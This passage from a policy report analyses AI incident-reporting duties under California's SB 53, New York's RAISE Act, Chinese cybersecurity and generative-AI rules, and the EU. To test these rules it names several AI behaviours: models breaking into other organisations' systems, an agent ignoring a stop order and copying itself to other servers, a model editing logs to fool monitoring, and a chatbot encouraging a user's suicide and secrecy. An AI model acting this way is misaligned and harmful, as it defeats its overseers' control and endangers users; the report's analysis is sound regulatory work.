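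Cal OES could add questions to its form, because the four required items are only a minimum. But SB 53 doesn't expressly let it demand answers, inspect logs or open an investigation. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists the tasks California still faces, including getting enough information about serious incidents to the government.

### Who must report and who can be fined

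The duty covers every frontier developer, regardless of revenue. A company that only builds a product on another developer's model is not covered, even if it was running the system when someone was hurt.

The computing power used to fine-tune an existing model counts towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. However, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. A start-up that makes light changes to a published model is therefore probably not a frontier developer.

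SB 53 encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report incidents involving models trained with too little computing power to count as frontier models. Guru told the August hearing that one of the models that broke into other organizations' systems during Anthropic's tests was not a frontier model, and she asked whether the threshold should be lower.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but under SB 53 only a *large* frontier developer can be fined for failing to. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

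A smaller frontier developer that conceals a death would break the law, but SB 53 fines only developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A company that first passes that threshold in June therefore can't be fined under SB 53 for failing to report an incident that autumn. The Attorney General could perhaps sue smaller developers under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

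A $1 million fine is not much of a threat to the large developers. It is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest of them, while the EU can fine a company 3 percent of its turnover. A company that considered only the fine might well prefer to pay it rather than disclose something embarrassing.

A large developer must also publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. Failing to follow the framework is a separate violation for which the developer can be fined. If a company promised in its framework to tell Cal OES about every theft of model weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, the Attorney General could fine it for not reporting one.

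The Attorney General first has to find out about the violation, and employees may be the best source. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the Attorney General that the company has violated the law, including by failing to report an incident. The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For this purpose, SB 53 uses a slightly broader definition of such incidents, which includes weight theft that damages only property. Companies don't have to report incidents that meet only the broader definition.

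Late amendments removed these whistleblower protections for contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the companies that test models for developers also lack them. This gap is unfortunate because an outside tester may be the first to see a model misbehave.

### What happens to a report

Developers file reports through a secure online portal on the web page of Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the state's hub for sharing information about cyber threats. Members of the public can also use the portal. A doctor, for example, could report an injury that the developer didn't know about. Reports from both groups are confidential. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

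California's Public Records Act doesn't apply to the reports, so a journalist can't obtain one with a records request. The legislature exempted them on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the Attorney General may send reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Other AI developers aren't among the listed recipients. LawAI notes that it is unclear what consequences a report will have after Cal OES receives it.

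The public may learn something from an annual summary. Under Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, with the first summary due by 1 January 2027. Few companies train models this large, so keeping them anonymous will be hard. If the first summary described a single death, readers could probably guess the company from the news. Cal OES may therefore publish little more than a count.

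California may never receive reports of some incidents, because Cal OES can adopt regulations that accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of SB 53's reporting rules. The federal standard must be at least substantially equivalent to those rules and must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require any report to the state. A developer can then declare to Cal OES that it intends to follow the federal standard, and it violates SB 53 if it fails to meet that standard.

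This option would spare developers from reporting the same event twice. It could also leave Cal OES with nothing to summarize if developers sent all their reports to the federal government and it didn't share them. Cal OES may have few federal rules to accept for now, since the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, as Mission Local noted.

### Confidential summaries of risk from internal use

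Even when no incident has happened, large frontier developers must every three months send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. The requirement covers models that a company uses for its own research or programming, possibly long before it releases them.

A developer must send the summaries quarterly unless it sets another "reasonable schedule" and informs Cal OES in writing. Cal OES receives only summaries, and only of assessments the developer has made. The developer can't easily avoid making assessments, because its published framework must describe how it assesses and manages these risks, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight.

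The summaries could partly make up for the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. If a model repeatedly evades monitoring inside the company, but the developer decides that this doesn't demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer doesn't have to file an incident report. An honest assessment of internal risk would still have to address the evasion, so Cal OES might learn about it from the next summary. But SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail, so the summary might cover it in a single vague sentence.

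Internal-use assessments have stricter protection than incident reports. Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the Public Records Act doesn't apply. Late amendments removed them from the bill's public disclosure requirements. When a developer releases a model, the public can read a summary of its risk assessment, but not what the company told the state about the model while only employees were using it.

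### Whether anyone has filed a report

No public record shows whether Cal OES has received any incident reports. Before SB 53 took effect, only three of 13 AI companies that a Stanford group studied regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025).

At the hearing in August 2026, Bauer-Kahan asked whether any reports had come in through the portal. Jonathan Snow, the deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, didn't answer yes or no. He said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their recent incidents, and that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had not met SB 53's threshold. Earlier in the hearing, Bauer-Kahan had said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

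An empty portal could mean that no critical safety incident has occurred, which is plausible because most categories require an injury or a disaster. It could also mean that a developer had an incident but chose not to report it or decided that it didn't qualify. Outsiders can't tell which is true because the reports are confidential and Cal OES has no express power to check a company's records. They won't be able to tell from the annual summary either, since a count of zero would be consistent with both explanations.

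Snow acknowledged that the state got its information about that summer's incidents from voluntary public disclosures. Afterwards, Cal OES briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53. The office was still writing its procedures for handling reports more than seven months after the law took effect. Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' own publications were probably more useful than anything the state would get under SB 53.

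A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Excluding minor incidents such as a stolen laptop is reasonable, but the legislators' complaint was about AI systems breaking into other organizations, which is much more serious. In November 2026, the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

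### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that, like California's SB 53, deal with incident reporting. Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring both. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three states' laws.

The three laws share a definition of a critical safety incident, but New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for a report instead of 15 days. A developer subject to both the New York and California laws would have to decide within three days whether an event qualifies, and could then send California much the same report.

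## China's cybersecurity incident reports

Most companies in China have four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, while New York allows 72 hours and California 15 days. The four-hour limit comes from the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since 1 November 2025, which LexBlog (2025) describes as China's first comprehensive incident reporting rules to apply across sectors. A direct loss of 5 million yuan (about $700,000) is enough to require a report, whereas property damage has to exceed $1 billion to count as catastrophic in California. But the measures cover damage to networks and data, so an AI model can do a lot of harm that its developer doesn't have to report under them.

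### What counts as a cybersecurity incident

In the Chinese text of its questions and answers on the measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gives a definition with three elements:

- a cause, such as human action, a cyberattack, a vulnerability, a defect or failure in software or hardware, or force majeure
- harm to networks or information systems, or to the data and business applications in them
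- a negative effect on the country, society or the economy

The open-ended list of causes excludes very little. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) gives the typical case of hackers who break into a company's network, then steal and release customer information. An engineer who deletes a database by mistake can also cause a cybersecurity incident, and so can a flood in a data centre.

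The English translation in China Law Library omits the words "business applications". These words could matter to AI developers because a chatbot sold to customers is a business application even when its servers are working normally.

The measures bind every network operator. *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, notes that the Cybersecurity Law defines a network as almost any system of computers that handles information. A company that runs a chatbot for users in China is clearly a network operator.

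Publishing a model's weights probably doesn't make the developer responsible for every copy. If a hospital downloads DeepSeek's R1 and runs it on its own servers, the hospital owns and manages that network, and DeepSeek may not know the copy exists.

### The four grades

An annex to the measures sorts incidents into four grades. Operators must report an incident only if it is "relatively major" or worse. These are the main figures, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025):

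| Grade | Outage of critical information infrastructure | People whose personal information leaks | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | 6 hours in total, or 24 hours for main functions | Over 100 million | Over RMB 100 million ($14 million) |
| Major | 1 hour in total, or 3 hours for main functions | Over 10 million | Over RMB 20 million ($2.8 million) |
| Relatively major | 10 minutes in total, or 30 minutes for main functions | Over 1 million | Over RMB 5 million ($700,000) |
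| Ordinary | Below these thresholds | Below these thresholds | Below these thresholds |

A company has to report an incident that meets any one of the thresholds. For example, a chatbot company that leaks the account details of 1.2 million users has to report the leak even if it loses no money. An incident that meets none of the thresholds but poses some threat to national security, social order, the economy or the public interest is classed as ordinary, and the measures don't require companies to report it.

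Critical information infrastructure means systems whose failure could seriously endanger national security, the economy or the public, such as those that run power grids and banks. For other companies, the outage thresholds depend on how many people are affected. According to Zhong Lun, a disruption to essential services is relatively major if it affects the work or daily life of more than 100,000 people, or of over 30 percent of the population of one or more prefecture-level regions (usually a city and its surroundings). These services include water, electricity, transport, medical care and shopping, so an attack on a large online retailer could qualify.

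The grades also depend on the kind of data involved. "Important data" is a legal category for data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked, and "core data" is a smaller, more sensitive category. Mayer Brown treats any leak or theft of important data as at least relatively major. Zhong Lun does so only if the leak poses a relatively serious threat to national security and social stability. The Chinese text of the 2023 draft annex contained the same condition, which makes Zhong Lun's reading more convincing. An operator can avoid a dispute with the CAC by reporting a leak of important data whether or not it meets this condition.

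The draft annex also graded attacks that altered government portals, major news sites or online platforms by how long the resulting illegal or harmful content stayed up and how widely it spread. An attack was relatively major if the content stayed on the home page for 30 minutes or on another page for two hours, or if it drew 1,000 shares on social media or 10,000 views. It was major if the content stayed on the home page for two hours or on another page for 12 hours, or if it drew 10,000 shares or 100,000 views.

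Those limits may have changed, because the CAC revised several other figures before it issued the final version. A total outage of critical infrastructure now counts as a "relatively major" incident after 10 minutes instead of 30. The CAC also raised the threshold for disruption in a prefecture-level region from 10 percent of the population to 30 percent.

Besides numerical thresholds, the annex has a catch-all for other threats to national security, social order or the public interest. A relatively serious threat of this kind puts an incident in the relatively major grade even if the damage can't be quantified. The Chinese duty is therefore less predictable than it appears from the table, and a developer with a politically sensitive incident would be unwise to rely on the numbers alone.

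### One, two or four hours

The deadline depends on what kind of system or operator is involved:

| Who or what is involved | First report goes to | Operator's deadline | Authority's deadline for passing on major and particularly major incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | The department that oversees its protection, and the police | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Central state bodies and their directly affiliated units | The body's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | 1 hour |
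| All other network operators | The provincial branch of the CAC | 4 hours | 1 hour |

These are maximums, and operators are supposed to report sooner if they can. Zhong Lun counts the four hours from detection.

An incident's severity determines whether an operator must report it and whether the authority that receives the report must pass it on, but it doesn't change the operator's deadline. A chatbot company that leaks the data of 150 million people has four hours to report the leak, which is in the highest grade, while a power company whose critical systems go down for 12 minutes has one hour, although that outage is graded only as relatively major. Stratfor's news brief *China* (2025) wrongly reported that operators would have between one and four hours depending on severity, and other press accounts wrongly gave every company one hour for a severe incident.

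The mistake may come from the 2023 draft. According to *Regulation aims for safer cybersecurity* (Cao, 2023), the draft gave operators one hour to report an "extremely serious" interruption of key information infrastructure. Anyone who read that as a rule for all extremely serious incidents would have expected the final measures to include the same rule.

The department that oversees the infrastructure has 30 minutes after receiving the operator's report to inform the CAC's national office and the Ministry of Public Security. Some press reports wrongly described this as a deadline for companies.

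Most AI developers will have four hours to report an incident, but the Chinese wording leaves it unclear whether they would have that long when a model damages someone else's critical infrastructure. The one-hour limit applies to incidents that *involve* critical information infrastructure. If a developer's AI agent shut down a grid company's control system, the grid company would have one hour to report. The developer might also have only one hour, if it had to report at all. Mayer Brown says the one-hour limit is for operators of critical infrastructure, in which case it would not apply to the developer.

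An operator must also follow any additional reporting rules for its industry and promptly inform the police if it suspects a crime. Members of the public can report incidents as well. The CAC has opened a hotline (12387), a website, two WeChat channels, an email address and a fax number.

### What the report contains

Zhong Lun lists the following contents:

1. the operator's name and basic information about the affected system
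2. the time, place, type and grade of the incident, its impact, and what the operator has done about it and with what effect
3. how the incident is likely to develop and what further harm it could do
4. a preliminary analysis of the cause
5. leads for an investigation, such as the possible attacker, the attack path and existing vulnerabilities
6. what the operator plans to do next and any help it needs
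7. protective measures taken at the site
8. anything else that the operator ought to report

After a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment, the second item must include the ransom amount, the payment method demanded and the deadline.

An operator that can't determine the cause or likely course of an incident within four hours can send the first two items and add the others later. In the China Law Library translation, the operator has 24 hours to add the rest, but both law firms describe a duty to supplement the report promptly, with no fixed limit. The operator must also report important new developments and findings.

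The first two items include the grade, which may be the hardest thing to determine. An engineer who finds an intruder in a database at 10 p.m. may not know by 2 a.m. whether the intruder copied 900,000 records or 1.1 million, and only the second number requires a report. A direct economic loss can take weeks to calculate. It is sensible to report when the figure could plausibly exceed the threshold and correct it afterwards, since a needless report does little harm and a late one can bring a penalty.

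The operator must submit a closing report through the same channel within 30 days of finishing its response. The report covers the causes, the emergency measures, the harm, who was responsible, the corrections made and the lessons learned. If the chatbot company resolves its leak on 10 May, the closing report is due by 9 June. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have 60 days for their final report, and California doesn't require one.

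Operators rely on other companies to detect many incidents, so the measures require them to put reporting duties in their contracts with providers of cybersecurity, system operation or maintenance services. These providers must promptly tell the operator about any incident they detect and help report it. Mayer Brown advises companies to write deadlines and audit rights into these contracts.

A model developer could be on either side of such a contract. It would need one with the firm that maintains its servers. If it sold a bank an AI agent to maintain the bank's systems, the bank would need a contract with the developer, and the developer would have to tell the bank about any incident the agent caused or detected. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has no such requirement.

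### Penalties and leniency

The measures leave penalties to existing laws, chiefly the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and set no fines of their own.

The Cybersecurity Law's fines were small before the legislature raised them in an October 2025 amendment. Under the Beijing police's penalty scale for the earlier law, an operator that failed to report an incident received a warning and an order to correct the failure. The police could fine it between RMB 10,000 and RMB 100,000 (about $1,400 to $14,000) only if it refused or if harm to network security followed. They could fine the responsible manager up to RMB 50,000. The Beijing police reserved the upper half of the range for very serious consequences, such as a leak of state secrets or the loss of evidence in a criminal case.

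Failing to report a leak of personal information can bring much larger fines. Zhong Lun warns that a breach of the measures may also violate the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to RMB 50 million (about $7 million) or 5 percent of annual turnover. The authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence, and can temporarily ban the people responsible from senior positions. For a large developer, the 5 percent maximum is higher than the EU's 3 percent. But this fine applies only if personal information is involved, so a developer could be fined much more for hiding a leak of user accounts than for hiding a more damaging outage.

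Operators and the individuals responsible face heavier penalties if they report an incident late, incompletely or falsely, or conceal it, and serious harm results. Officials who fail to pass reports on can also be held to account.

An operator may receive a lighter penalty, or none, if it took reasonable and necessary precautions, followed its emergency plan, effectively reduced the harm and reported on time. A developer that left a database open to the internet without a password would fail the first of these conditions, even if it called the hotline within ten minutes.

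The prospect of leniency gives companies a clearer reason to report than the European Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But the authorities can choose whether to grant leniency, and a company has only hours to decide whether to report, long before it can know whether they will consider its precautions reasonable.

### Whether a model's misbehaviour counts

A model developer is a network operator, and a model's misbehaviour could count as a software defect or as another cause, since the list of causes is open-ended. Whether the developer has to report therefore depends mostly on what the model damages.

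The clearest case is a model that damages data. For example, an online shop in Shanghai might use an AI agent to tidy up its order records, and the agent might delete them along with the backups, costing the shop RMB 8 million. The shop should report this to the Shanghai branch of the CAC within four hours, even though nobody attacked it, because a software failure destroyed data and caused a loss above RMB 5 million. California wouldn't require the model's developer to report the incident.

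It is less clear whether the developer must also report. The measures require operators to report incidents, but the definition doesn't specify whether a developer must report damage to a customer's network. If the agent ran on the developer's servers and those servers worked normally, the developer could argue that the incident was only the shop's. The CAC could reply that the developer was providing a service through a network and that the service caused the damage. The EU rules are similarly unclear about harm that a model causes through another company's product, though a recital connects the two.

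If a chatbot persuades a user to stop taking heart medication, the user may die, but the network, the data and the application remain intact. The death may have a negative effect on society, but that satisfies only one element of the definition. The measures set no threshold for deaths or injuries, which are central to the rules in both the EU and California.

A developer might still have to report bad output on the theory that the chatbot itself, as a business application, has been harmed. The argument is strong if an intruder has tampered with the model or planted a backdoor (a hidden instruction that changes its behaviour in certain situations). It is much weaker if the model has given bad advice since its release, because then nothing has happened to the application, and counting every poor answer as "harm" would make the definition meaningless.

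Judging by the 2023 draft, the rule on illegal content doesn't fill this gap either, because it applies only when an attack alters a website or platform. China's separate rules on generative AI cover prohibited content that a chatbot generates without an attack.

China's rules cover loss of control only when it causes certain kinds of damage. If an agent ignored an order to stop and copied itself to ten more of its developer's own servers, the developer might have no duty to report it. The copying might slow the servers for an hour, but any effect on the country, society or the economy would be hard to identify. There might also be no duty to report a model that edited a log to deceive the developer's monitoring. Editing a log alters data, but the losses would be far below RMB 5 million. California, by contrast, may require a report of such deception.

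The best argument for a reporting duty in these cases relies on the catch-all for other serious threats. A developer could conclude that an agent able to escape its controls poses a relatively serious threat to the public interest, even though it has done little damage so far. But the catch-all covers only threats that come from a cybersecurity incident, and an event counts as one only if it harms a network, system, data or application.

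### Data breaches and software vulnerabilities

A company whose incident falls below the thresholds may still have to report it under another Chinese law. Conventus Law's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures In China* (2025) explains that companies must report cybersecurity incidents under the Cybersecurity Law, data security incidents under the Data Security Law, and personal information breaches under the Personal Information Protection Law. A single theft of user records could fall under all three laws.

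According to DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025), the measures give further guidance on when and how to report under all three laws. The Personal Information Protection Law has no minimum number of affected people, so a developer that leaks 50,000 users' conversations shouldn't rely on the measures' one-million-person threshold as a reason not to report.

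The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has its own emergency plan for data security incidents in the sectors it regulates. The plan covers data that is altered, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used. It also has four grades of incident. Its definition is wider in one respect, because harm to the lawful rights of a single person or organisation is enough. A competitor's theft of a small company's training data could therefore be a data security incident even without a noticeable effect on the country, society or the economy.

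A 2021 regulation covers vulnerabilities in network products, which include both hardware and software. It requires a product's maker to report a vulnerability to the same ministry within two days of learning about it. Unlike the duty to report cybersecurity incidents, this duty is triggered by a hazard, so it applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw.

A programming error that lets strangers read other users' chats is clearly a vulnerability. A jailbreak resembles one but is harder to classify, because it exploits how the model learned to respond and there may be no faulty code to repair. If the ministry counted jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, Chinese developers would have to report a very large number of them, and far earlier than European or Californian developers would.

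Since 20 August 2026, companies that handle important data have also had to assess their data security risks every year and send the results to the department that regulates them. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued these rules with two other departments, and its national office collects the assessments and shares them with the police and the state security authorities, among others. Like California's summaries of risk from internal use, the assessments can alert the government to a weakness before anything goes wrong. But they concern data security, and a company could complete one honestly without mentioning how its models behave.

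### The amended Cybersecurity Law and guidance on AI emergencies

China amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, four days before the measures took effect, and added an article about AI. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research, improve ethical guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. The article doesn't create a duty to report AI incidents. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, points out that the article is in a chapter on what the government will do to support cybersecurity, and that it places no new binding obligations on developers.

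The most detailed Chinese document on AI incidents is a guide to emergency response for generative AI services from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 dated it 15 September 2025, according to China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025), and released it a week later. It sorts incidents into ten categories, as MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports. Three are especially relevant to developers:

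- content security, including illegal information and a model that shares hacking techniques
- data security, including leaks and the poisoning of training data
- cyberattacks, including attacks that tamper with a model or overload the service

The guide has four levels of severity, like the measures, but it grades incidents by the importance of the service or data affected, the loss to the business and the harm to society. For example, large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security falls under the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data falls under the second.

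This scheme suits AI much better than the annex to the measures, because a model's output can put an incident in the highest grade without any damage to a network. Under the guide, companies should also prepare for incidents by training a response team, holding drills and monitoring the model's inputs and outputs in real time. During an incident, they may have to suspend the service or retrain the model, and they should notify regulators if the incident is significant. Afterwards they should review what happened and update their plans.

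The guide can't by itself require companies to notify regulators, although Concordia AI describes it as doing so. In the foreword to a later draft in the same series, TC260 says these guides are technical documents meant to spread knowledge of standards and offer practical guidance. A developer wouldn't break the law simply by ignoring the guide, but it would find it harder to claim leniency under the measures. Leniency depends on reasonable precautions and a proper emergency plan, and a regulator could easily take the guide as a description of both.

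The guide barely covers the most extreme risks. Concordia AI found brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks but nothing on loss of control or other dangerous misuse. The omission is surprising because TC260 has addressed loss of control elsewhere. The 2025 version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published with the national computer emergency response centre, made preventing loss of control one of its principles (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The framework isn't binding either, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks it could preview future technical standards and possibly regulations.

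Zhang and colleagues also note that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention. They conclude that the country's existing rules focus mainly on harmful content and security problems, and much less on catastrophes. The reporting measures fit that description, since a company must report a ten-minute outage at a power plant but may not have to report an AI agent that has escaped its controls and has not yet caused damage.

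Chinese authorities have begun to address AI agents, so far mostly with advice. In 2026 the Ministry of State Security published a manual on the safe use of OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent, and warned that it could spread misinformation. AI Safety in China reports that the national emergency response centre wrote separate guidance for users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, and that TC260 drafted a practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing the agent. Following this advice would make an incident less likely, but the cybersecurity measures would still set the deadline for reporting one to the government.

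## When a chatbot's output does harm: prohibited content and a user's death

China's cybersecurity measures rarely apply to what a chatbot tells its users, because bad output usually leaves the network and its data intact. Separate Chinese rules cover the output and require reports that neither California nor the EU would require.

Two hypothetical cases show how much the three laws differ. In the first, a public chatbot tells a user that the Communist Party should be overthrown, and three million people see a screenshot of the answer, but nobody is hurt. In the second, conversations with a chatbot contribute to a user's suicide.

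### Article 14 of China's generative AI measures

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since 15 August 2023 to services offered to the public in China. Article 4 lists content that these services must not generate. The list begins with incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, and it also includes separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information. The answer in the first event clearly falls within this list.

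Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must do three things:

1. stop generating and transmitting the content, and remove it
2. correct the problem, for example by training the model further
3. report to the relevant authorities

Under the second step, deleting the answer isn't enough, because the model might produce it again. An April 2023 draft gave providers three months to retrain the model, but the final version sets no deadline.

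The reporting duty in Article 14 starts when the provider discovers the content. The content doesn't have to spread or hurt anyone, so the provider must report an answer even if only one user saw it. Article 14 doesn't set a deadline for the report. In the Chinese text, "promptly" applies to stopping and removing the content, not to reporting it.

The cybersecurity measures also deal with illegal content, but on quite different terms:

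| | Generative AI measures, Article 14 | Cybersecurity reporting measures |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | The provider discovers illegal content | An attack alters a website or platform, which then spreads illegal or harmful content |
| Minimum severity | None | For example, 1,000 shares or 10,000 views |
| Deadline | None stated | Four hours for most companies |
| Recipient | "Relevant" authorities | Provincial branch of the CAC |

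The figures for shares and views come from the final annex, which kept the limits in the 2023 draft and is translated in Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). Provincial authorities can also declare that content has spread widely enough, so a company whose numbers are just below the limits can't be sure it is safe.

The cybersecurity measures probably don't apply to the screenshot, because nobody attacked the chatbot, even though three million views is 300 times the lowest threshold. If an intruder had posted the same sentence on the company's home page, the company would have had to report it within four hours.

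A jailbreak is harder to classify. A user who tricks the chatbot into calling for revolution has in a sense attacked it, but hasn't altered the platform or the model other users get. The better reading is that only Article 14 applies. A company that suspects something worse, such as tampering with the model, should assume it has four hours to report.

Read literally, Article 14 is unworkable for a large service. A chatbot that answers hundreds of millions of questions a day will produce some prohibited content every day, and the authorities can't want a separate report on each answer. Providers presumably report the serious cases and deal with the rest themselves. TC260's emergency response guide could help them decide which cases to report, since it grades incidents by their harm to society, but Article 14 doesn't give them that choice. A regulator that wants to punish a provider can therefore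 probably find something the provider failed to report.

### Fines for not reporting prohibited content

The generative AI measures leave most penalties to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Article 49 of the amended Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to manage what their users publish (English text in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, CSET, Georgetown University, 2026). An operator that discovers prohibited information must immediately stop transmitting it, prevent it from spreading, keep records and report it. The social media platform where the screenshot spread would therefore have a duty to report separate from the chatbot company's.

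Article 69 allows fines of RMB 50,000 to RMB 500,000 (about $7,000 to $70,000) for failing to report. If the consequences are exceptionally severe, the fine is RMB 2 million to RMB 10 million (about $280,000 to $1.4 million), and the authorities can close the operator's app or revoke its licence.

It is unclear whether these fines apply to a chatbot's own answers. Article 49 begins with information that users publish, and a chatbot is not a user. But the sentence that creates the reporting duty refers to prohibited information in general, so a regulator could plausibly apply it to the chatbot company too.

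A provider may still hesitate to report a minor case. DLA Piper warns that reporting a minor cybersecurity incident may lead the authorities to examine a company's data compliance as a whole. A report about one bad answer could have the same effect.

### The same answer in California and the EU

California's SB 53 would not require the developer to report the answer, however many people saw it, because offensive or subversive content doesn't fit any of the law's four incident categories. Three require physical injury or a disaster, and the fourth concerns a model that deceives its own developer. A state law that made companies report political speech to the government would also face an obvious First Amendment challenge.

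In the EU, the developer has nothing to report. The only incident category that could apply covers breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A chatbot's call to remove a ruling party breaches no such obligation, because it is political speech, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights generally protects.

Other kinds of output could also cause a serious incident. For example, a chatbot might invent criminal records for thousands of real people and repeat them whenever someone asks about those people. EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and data protection is a right under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Thousands of false records would probably amount to the significant, large-scale interference that the European Commission looks for. A signatory of the Code of Practice would then have 15 days to report to the AI Office. A single false record,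 however upsetting, probably wouldn't be enough.

Racist output is a less certain case. The category requires a breach of an obligation in EU law, and much of the EU's hate speech law requires member states to criminalise certain speech but does not require companies to prevent it. If the same chatbot screened job applicants and rejected them by ethnicity, the relevant obligation would come from EU discrimination law.

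The EU supervises harmful content through another law, the Digital Services Act. On 31 August 2026 it added ChatGPT to the Act's list of services that face greater legal scrutiny, making it the first chatbot on the list, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the risks of their services every year, including illegal content and harm to elections. One bad answer might appear in such an assessment, but it wouldn't start a reporting deadline.

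### A user's death under the EU's causation test

Suppose that a man in Lyon talks to a chatbot every evening for four months about wanting to die. At first the chatbot suggests a helpline. Later it stops, advises him not to tell his sister, and answers his questions about methods. He kills himself. The developer runs the chatbot itself, on its own model with systemic risk, so no second company's role could complicate the case.

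Under the EU's definition of a serious incident, the developer must report even a single death if an incident or malfunction of the chatbot "directly or indirectly" led to it.

The European Commission explains those words in its draft guidance on high-risk systems. A malfunction is a cause if, without it, "the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred", or probably would not have.

The phrase "in its concrete form" matters a great deal for suicide, which usually has several causes. If the man used a method he learned from the chatbot, his death in that form probably wouldn't have happened without the chatbot, even if, as the developer might argue, he was already ill and would have died anyway. The causal link is weaker if the chatbot only discouraged him from talking to his sister, and weaker still if it only failed to repeat the helpline number.

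The developer might also argue that the man's own decision came between the conversations and his death. The guidance suggests that another person's decision doesn't necessarily break the causal link between an AI system and a harm. In one example, a system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on that reading and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. The system has indirectly caused the harm even though the doctor made the final decision. A suicidal user differs from a doctor, but he is, if anything, less able to resist bad advice.

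A better defence is based on how the man used the chatbot. The guidance limits causation to intended uses and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and it excludes harm due to unexpected use or unexpected errors by users. Confiding in a chatbot about despair is plainly foreseeable, but if he got the information by pretending to write a crime novel, the developer could say that he had deceived the system. This would be hard to maintain if the developer had trained the model to recognise that trick, since the training would suggest that the developer had foreseen it.

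Finally, there has to be an incident or malfunction. The draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance and gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example. A chatbot that drops its helpline advice after a few weeks fits this description well. A developer could dispute this only by claiming that the chatbot had behaved as intended, and few companies would want to make that claim in writing.

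The developer doesn't have to settle all this before reporting, since a reasonable suspicion is enough under the Code. If the man's sister sends his conversations to the company on 4 May, and the company has signed the Code, it has until 14 May to report.

A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will have talked to many people who later kill themselves, and its developer can't suspect the model in every case. The developer should report a death only when the conversations themselves contain evidence, such as encouragement, secrecy or instructions.

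### Why SB 53 doesn't cover the death

If the man had lived in Oakland, the developer almost certainly wouldn't have to report his death under SB 53.

The loss of control category requires only one death, but the developer must have lost control of the model. The family could argue that the chatbot was outside its developer's control because it gave answers that its training was supposed to prevent. SB 53 doesn't define the term, so the argument isn't absurd. But the developer could have ended the conversation or switched off the service at any time. If every failed safeguard counted as a loss of control, the category would cover nearly any harmful answer, which seems far from what the legislature intended.

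The other categories fit even less well. Nobody gained access to the model's weights. The chatbot may have misled the man, but SB 53 covers only deception aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. One death also falls far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

More deaths might not change the answer. Suppose the same flaw contributed to 60 suicides in a year. The developer could argue that these were 60 separate incidents, and that encouraging suicide isn't among the crimes SB 53 lists. A prosecutor might answer that some of the deaths amounted to murder, but murder would be hard to prove even against a human.

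The 24-hour rule also applies only to critical safety incidents, so a developer that sees from its logs that a user is about to kill himself has no duty under SB 53 to alert anyone.

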